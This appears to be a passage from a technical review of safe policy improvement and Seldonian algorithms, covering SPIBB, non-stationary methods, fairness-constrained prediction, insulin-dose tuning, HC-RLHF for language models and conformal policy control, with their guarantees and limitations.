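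On the simplified gridworld, only the bootstrap with cross-validation changed the policy when given 50 trajectories, but every version improved it when given 700. On mountain car, the approximate method found improvements from as few as 50 trajectories, while the exact one needed hundreds. With 5,000 trajectories, the algorithms returned a policy in every trial. On the simulated advertising problem, the approximate method could improve the policy with 1,000 trajectories, and Thomas reports that both methods did so reliably with data from a few thousand users. Cross-validation helped the exact method a lot, but it slightly hurt the approximate one on the gridworld with 700 trajectories, probably because overfitting was no longer a problem and the restriction only excluded good policies.

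With hundreds of trajectories, Daedalus2 came close to the best possible policy on the gridworld and mountain car. It usually did better than a single round of improvement with the same amount of data, because each improved policy generates trajectories that reveal more about better policies. These results are encouraging, but the gridworld and advertising episodes had at most 10 steps, so the problem of long episodes hardly arose.

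Earlier guarantees in reinforcement learning required far more data. A probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithm guarantees that, after a limited number of time steps, its policy will with high probability be within a chosen distance of the best possible one. By Thomas's account, an algorithm that Lattimore and Hutter published in 2012 needs about 10^17 time steps for this guarantee on a gridworld similar to the one in the thesis, whereas Thomas's methods find a high-confidence improvement after about 10^3. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 10^17 is the number of steps a theorem requires for a nearly optimal policy, while 10^3 is the number an experiment needed for some improvement.

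Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, is closer to Thomas's approach. It runs the current policy to find a better one, runs the current policy again to collect data for a statistical check, and then either switches or stops. Kakade and Langford gave the required amounts of data only up to unspecified constants, which suggests that they didn't intend anyone to run the algorithm with a strict guarantee. When Thomas worked the amounts out, a single improvement on the gridworld took more trajectories than Thomas's methods needed to get close to the best policy. The algorithm must also be able to restart the environment from states drawn from a chosen distribution, which is impossible with old records. On the other hand, if the current policy is far enough from the best one, conservative policy iteration will with high probability improve it, whereas Thomas's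 algorithms never guarantee a change. Thomas called the comparison unfair, because Kakade and Langford had not designed their algorithm to compete with methods like those in the thesis.

### Caution when data are scarce

Thomas's safety test accepts or rejects a whole policy. If the data strongly support a change in one state but contain little evidence about another, a candidate that changes both may fail, and the algorithm then returns no new policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed deciding separately for each action in each state. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to whichever of the other actions looks best in a model estimated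 from the data. Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third is rare in the data. The new policy keeps the third at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the other two looks better in the model.

Laroche and colleagues compared the methods on a 5×5 gridworld over 100,000 randomly generated data sets. Ordinary learning improved the policy on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. Thomas's method was nearly safe but too cautious with small data sets, and even with large ones its policies performed well below the best policy. They ran it at δ = 0.9, the best setting in their search, which would permit bad policies in up to 90% of runs. Its bounds are so conservative that it was still nearly safe, and at δ = 0.05 it would have returned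 even fewer policies. SPIBB had better average results and did well even in its worst 1% of runs.

SPIBB's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. With probability 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the old one by no more than

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] × √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − (estimated improvement)

where V_max is the largest possible return, γ is the factor that discounts later rewards, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the 5×5 gridworld, with γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of N = 20, the first term is about 128. Performance there lies between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is empty. Getting the first term down to 0.1 would take more than 30 million observations of each action in each state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the amount of data needed as substantial.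 In practice, users pick a threshold that works and rely on experiments for evidence of safety. SPIBB also needs to observe the full state, which Thomas's method does not. Its advantage is in long episodes, where importance sampling does badly.

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow had tried another remedy in 2016. They considered every model of the environment compatible with the data and looked for the policy whose advantage over the old one was largest in the worst case. Finding this policy exactly is computationally intractable (NP-hard), so they proposed an approximation. Laroche and colleagues, who proposed a competing method, left the approximation out of their comparison, partly because its safety test failed every time in their experiments, which covered only a small set of problems.

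Several recent methods need less data. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, let SPIBB pool observations when the user knows that the same probability applies in many places, such as the chance of slipping on an icy floor. On some test problems, this reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100. But a single wrong estimate then affects many decisions, and in the worst runs on three problems, the new policy fell further below the old one than it did with standard SPIBB. All these losses were within the limit that the guarantee allows, but for one problem, a simulated taxi, that limit was about 2,895. A higher threshold reduced the losses. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, also reduces the data needed by orders of magnitude, in problems where each variable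 depends on only a few others. It also proves guarantees for cases where the user must estimate the old policy from the records, as a hospital would.

Other researchers have returned to testing several candidates, which Thomas had left as an open question. If an algorithm tests k candidates at an error rate of δ/k each, the total error rate is still at most δ. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses this to choose among ready-made policies for a robot that must work with unfamiliar partners. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines it with SPIBB's idea of falling back on the old policy. Its algorithm finds a set of policies that all look nearly optimal and uses the old policy wherever they disagree. It produces five candidates by varying how readily it falls back, and returns the first one that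 passes.

Sawarni and colleagues compared their algorithm with two versions of Thomas's method on artificial data. The new algorithm's error rate stayed at or below 5%, and with about 1,000 or more observations, it found improvements more often than the other methods. With 500 or fewer observations, it did worse than testing only the policy that looked best. The experiments involved only a single choice between two treatments, not a sequence of decisions. The algorithm's test relies on a normal approximation, so in Thomas's terms the algorithm is only semi-safe.

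An agent that can keep collecting data can also improve in small steps. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove that performance rises steadily when each new policy stays close enough to the last. Their algorithm matched or beat PPO, a widely used learning method, on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. Their work extends safe improvement to large neural networks, but the agent has to try out every intermediate policy, which a hospital might not allow.

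### Environments that change and data that lie

All these methods assume that the environment stays the same between episodes. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that each policy's performance changes smoothly over time and that the agent's own actions don't cause the change. Its algorithm, SPIN, uses importance sampling to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode, then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to forecast future performance. To measure the forecast's uncertainty, SPIN creates many alternative sets of estimates by randomly flipping the signs of the deviations from the curve. The old policy's future performance is uncertain too, so SPIN switches only if the candidate's lower bound is above the old policy's upper bound.

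They compared SPIN with a similar algorithm that assumes a stable environment, using a simulated recommendation system in which users' interests drift. The target error rate was 5%.

| Speed of change | Errors when assuming stability | Errors with SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The algorithm that ignored change was harmed most when the change was slow. Fast change makes its estimates so noisy that it rarely finds enough evidence to switch policies, whereas slow change leaves the estimates precise enough to justify a switch, but wrong. SPIN's error rate went slightly over the target because its intervals are only approximate. When nothing changed, it improved the policy less than the other algorithm did. SPIN also reuses test data, as Daedalus2 does, but its error rate was zero when nothing changed, which suggests that Thomas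 was right to expect little harm from this, at least on this problem. SPIN offers no protection against sudden changes, such as damage to a robot.

Thomas's guarantee also depends on the data being genuine. In 2020, Ozisik and Thomas examined how robust safe algorithms are when someone has corrupted the data.

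## Seldonian algorithms and constraints chosen by the user

Safe policy improvement guards against one harm, a drop in the policy's average return. This is enough only if the return captures everything the user cares about. A doctor adjusting a patient's insulin wants better blood sugar overall, but also assurance that dangerously low blood sugar won't become more common. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presented a framework that lets the user specify such a harm separately from the return.

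The user supplies a function g that measures the undesirable behavior of a solution θ, which can be a policy, a classifier or any other model. Behavior is unacceptable if g(θ) is above zero. An algorithm a takes the data D and returns the solution a(D), and it must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

As in the thesis, only the data are random. Setting g(π) = ρ₋ − ρ(π) recovers safe policy improvement, so the thesis's algorithms are a special case with one fixed definition of harm. Returning No Solution Found counts as acceptable behavior.

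### A goal for the designer

Most machine learning algorithms search for the solution θ that maximizes some objective f(θ), such as accuracy. Thomas and colleagues instead wrote down a goal for the person who designs the algorithm, which they call a Seldonian optimization problem:

maximize f(a) over algorithms a, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i

The constraints apply to the algorithm because any single solution is either acceptable or not. Requiring high confidence in each solution separately would bring back the multiple comparisons problem. Each constraint has its own error rate, so a user who needs two constraints to hold at the same time has to combine them into one.

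The designer first writes the goal in this form, then decides which definitions of g the algorithm will accept and how the user will enter them, and finally builds an algorithm that satisfies the constraints for any g of that kind. Finding the best such algorithm is generally intractable, so the designer must meet the constraints but need only try to maximize f. An algorithm that meets the constraints is called Seldonian.

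Thomas and colleagues argue that this moves the burden of preventing harm from the user to the designer. In their reinforcement learning algorithm, for example, the user can give an episode a score of −1 if something bad happened and 0 if not. The user has to recognize harm in the record of an episode, but doesn't need to know which policies cause it. The user still has to define the harm, which can be the hardest part of the problem, and choose the tolerance and δ.

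Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Asimov's three laws of robotics are absolute; the first forbids a robot from harming a human. Thomas and colleagues note that these laws failed in Seldon's universe because they did not account for probability, and that Seldon worked on a problem that would probably have needed probabilistic constraints.

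They call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as the normality assumption behind Student's t-test. They also warn designers against calling such an algorithm Seldonian just by restricting its stated use to data that meet the assumptions, when real data won't.

### Why a penalty does not give the same guarantee

A more familiar way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty for it from the objective. Thomas and colleagues used an artificial hiring problem to show what goes wrong with this approach. Half the applicants belong to group A, with an average aptitude of 1, and half to group B, with an average of −1. Each applicant's résumé score equals their aptitude plus random noise. The noise and the aptitudes within each group both have a standard deviation of 1, so the most accurate prediction of aptitude is two-thirds of the résumé score. The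 average prediction is 0.67 for group A and −0.67 for group B, which underrates group A by 0.33 and overrates group B by the same amount.

The gap of 0.67 arises because minimizing squared error with noisy scores pulls every prediction toward the overall average. The usual explanations for such a gap don't apply, since the groups are equally large, the data are unbiased, the formula never uses group membership, and more data would not help.

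A penalty changes the quantity to be minimized to

mean squared error + λ × |gap between the groups' average errors|

In simulations, the average gap fell to 0.1 when λ was about 4.9. But Thomas and colleagues could find this value only by simulating many data sets from a distribution that a real user would not know. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user sets the largest acceptable gap directly, in the same units as the predictions.

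Even a well-chosen λ controls only the gap in the sample. A formula fitted to a few hundred applicants may show no gap among them but a large one among the next few hundred. The penalty method returns that formula anyway, whereas a Seldonian algorithm first puts it through a safety test. The guarantee comes from this test, though a penalty can still help to choose the candidate, as it does in one of the paper's algorithms.

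The test increases the amount of data needed. With a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the strictly Seldonian version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needed data from about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time. The quasi-Seldonian version, based on the t-test, needed about 10,000. Both kept their error rates below 5%.

### Predicting students' grades

The first experiment with real data used records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to use nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's grade point average (GPA), on a scale from 0 to 4, over the first three semesters of university. The constraint allowed a gap of at most 0.05 between the average prediction errors for women and men, with δ = 0.05. Thomas and colleagues used only quasi-Seldonian algorithms here and predicted each student's GPA after training on all the other students.

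| Method | Average error for women minus average error for men |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with penalty, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

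The three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept the gap within the limit, but their squared errors were slightly larger overall. They are designed to stay within the limit with about 95% probability. The penalty method with λ = 1 came close to their results, but the user had no way to know in advance to pick 1 instead of 0.1.

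This experiment is weak evidence about the 95% itself. Any two of the 43,303 training sets differ by only one student, so they can't show how often the algorithm would fail on fresh data. A second experiment, with classifiers, tested this properly. Thomas and colleagues drew 250 random training sets of each size and checked the resulting classifiers on other students. The classifiers predicted whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness:

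| Definition | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The lower group's rate of positive predictions is at least 80% of the higher group's |
| Demographic parity | The two rates of positive predictions differ by at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | The false negative rates differ by at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | The false positive rates differ by at most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error rate are similar, with a tolerance of 0.35 |

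The user enters the definition as a formula using such rates. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines them into a bound on g. Thomas and colleagues tested a strictly Seldonian version and a quasi-Seldonian one, and both broke the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and every amount of data. With little data, they often returned no solution, or a less accurate one. With enough data, they were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

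Two fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition of fairness. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact and Fairlearn was not designed for it. But both methods also often produced unfair classifiers on small training sets under definitions they were designed for. Neither is designed to limit the probability of returning an unfair classifier.

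Some definitions of fairness conflict. In the hiring example, the groups' true averages differ by 2, so no formula can give both groups the same average prediction and the same average error. A user who demands both should nearly always get No Solution Found.

### Adjusting insulin doses

The third experiment returned to reinforcement learning. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a bolus calculator tells them how much:

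dose = (blood glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrates in the meal/CR

CF and CR must be tuned for each person. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the years. Too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. They focused on one simulated adult, who ate three randomly sized meals a day at random times, and later repeated the work with all ten adults in the simulator.

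The constraint compares low blood sugar under the new and old policies:

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | old policy] − E[r′(H) | θ]

Here −r′(H) measures how much low blood sugar occurred on day H, with especially large penalties for dangerous levels. The constraint therefore forbids making low blood sugar worse than before, but doesn't require the old level to be acceptable.

Thomas and colleagues avoided the problem of long products of importance weights, which a day's many measurements could have created, by drawing the pair (CF, CR) at random once a day. The algorithm learns a better distribution for these draws, so each day needs only one importance weight, for that day's pair. The patient's settings must therefore vary randomly from day to day while the data accumulate. The algorithm chooses only from a short list of candidate distributions supplied by the user. It tests them all, with a correspondingly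 smaller error rate for each, and returns the one with the best predicted performance among those that pass. Because it uses the t-test, it is only quasi-Seldonian.

The comparison algorithm was nearly identical but had no constraint. Its objective penalized low blood sugar, and it returned the policy with the highest estimated performance. Over 200 trials, it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, because it relied on noisy estimates. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm did not do so in any trial, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues present this as a proof of principle and say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

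### From bandits to language models

Researchers soon applied the framework to other problems, and *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these extensions. In 2019, Metevier and colleagues adapted it to contextual bandits, with fairness constraints that the user defines. In 2022, Giguere and colleagues gave fairness guarantees that remain valid when the mix of people changes between training and use. In work by Zorzi and colleagues, a robot chooses among ready-made policies, and the user sets constraints such as avoiding collisions. They improved the estimates by inferring from old data how each teammate behaves.

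*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), which Thomas co-authored, applies the framework to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and maximizes helpfulness while trying to keep average harm below a limit. The 2025 paper's method, HC-RLHF, adds a safety test.

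The harm score C comes from pairs of responses to the same prompt x, in which people have marked one response, y⁺, as more harmful than the other, y⁻. Training fits C so that

Pr(y⁺ is more harmful than y⁻) = 1/(1 + exp(−[C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻)]))

The constraint is then g = (average harm score of the model's responses) − τ, where τ is the user's limit. The algorithm splits the prompts into two sets. It trains the language model on the first set, requiring the average score plus a safety margin to stay below τ. The margin grows with the spread of the scores and makes the model more likely to pass the later test. The trained model then responds to the held-out second set, the harm model scores the responses, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average score. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model.

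Chittepu and colleagues tested three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. GPT-4 compared the Llama models' answers to 100 new prompts and judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. In another experiment with Llama, they tried five limits, from 0 down to −12, with 4,000 prompts held back for the test. HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest, but they ran each setting only once.

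To check the guarantee, they trained the smallest model 30 times with δ = 0.1 and found no failures. Thirty independent runs without a failure would be just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but these runs weren't fully independent because their training sets were resamples of the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would catch a bad one.

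The bound applies to the learned score, so it limits real harm only to the extent that the score tracks it. If the harm model rates a dangerous answer as harmless, that answer will count as harmless in both the safety test and the check on a large held-out data set, because both use the same model. Chittepu and colleagues also use zero as the threshold, although nothing in their training makes zero the boundary between harmful and harmless. Training depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the human judgments equally well. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push harmful responses' scores up and harmless ones' down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out.

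Chittepu and colleagues prove their guarantee by assuming that the scores are normally distributed. This makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian by the standard of the 2019 paper, although they also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality. They also assume that the distribution of prompts stays the same, but acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

### Rare harms and harms nobody specified

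The average harm score can be below zero even when one answer is disastrous. For example, if 99 answers score −5 and one scores 100, the average is −3.95. The framework lets the user address this by defining g as the frequency of disasters minus a tolerance, such as 1 in 1,000.

The user then needs enough data to check the constraint. Suppose the user can observe the new policy directly, without importance weights. Showing with 95% confidence that disasters occur in fewer than one in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases with no disasters, using an exact test for yes-or-no events. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million. The t-test can wrongly approve a dangerous policy. If 100 cases contain no disaster, the data have no variation, so the margin of error is zero and the policy passes. A policy that causes disasters in 1% of cases, ten times the tolerance, would pass this way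 about 37% of the time, far more than the 5% the user agreed to. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms that make the framework practical are therefore least reliable for the rarest harms.

A more basic objection is that people can't write down every harm in advance. In his thesis, Thomas cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the danger of badly specified goals. The 2019 paper excludes from its scope harms that the user never considered, as well as the problem of giving machines human values. It addresses users who know what they want to prevent but have no practical way to tell the algorithm. This is a fair reply but an incomplete one, because the algorithm still optimizes its objective within the constraints and may worsen anything they omit. The constraint on low blood sugar, for instance, doesn't limit the total amount of insulin, although Thomas and colleagues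 note that high insulin levels also do harm over time. A user can add a constraint against such a side effect only after noticing it.

### Certifying a policy or restraining it

A Seldonian algorithm certifies what it returns. Prinster and colleagues object that it can't regulate an existing model that someone else has trained, and offer a method that can. Conformal policy control starts from a policy π₀ that the user already considers safe and an optimized policy π₁ that may not be. It combines them by capping how much more likely an action can become:

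π_β(a|x) ∝ min(π₁(a|x), β π₀(a|x))

Suppose π₀ chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, π₁ with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and β is 2. The cap leaves the first action at 0.2 and lowers the second from 0.8 to 0.2, so after rescaling each has probability 0.5. The policy stays close to π₀ when β is small and approaches π₁ as β grows. The method starts with the smallest β and raises it gradually, using reweighted data from earlier policies to estimate the risk at each step. It stops before the estimate, plus an allowance for the unknown next case, exceeds the user's limit α.

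Conformal policy control and the Seldonian approach partly overlap. A Seldonian safety test can also check someone else's model, though it can only accept or reject it. In his thesis, Thomas had already mixed new policies with the initial one before testing them. Conformal policy control goes further by calibrating how much to restrain the model, so a model that would fail a safety test may still be of some use.

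The guarantees also differ. Conformal policy control limits the expected loss, averaged over data sets as well as future cases, to α plus a term that depends on how much a single data point can change β. Leaving that term aside, suppose α is 0.1 and the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A method could return a policy that always violates the constraint for 10% of data sets and a policy that never does for the rest. It would satisfy the average guarantee but break a Seldonian guarantee with the same limit and δ = 0.05, which allows a bad policy for at most 5% of data sets. Conversely, a Seldonian algorithm with that guarantee may return a policy that always violates the constraint for 5% of data sets and one that violates it in 10% of cases for the rest. Its average violation rate would be 14.5%, which is above α. Prinster and colleagues accept that neither guarantee is simply stronger.

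In an experiment on designing sequences that resemble biological molecules, the share of invalid proposals rose above 80% without control. Conformal policy control kept the share near the chosen limit, and moderate limits led to better designs, probably because the system wasted fewer trials on invalid ones. The exact weights in the theorem require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximated them. In practice, their method also relies on an approximation that its formal guarantee doesn't cover.
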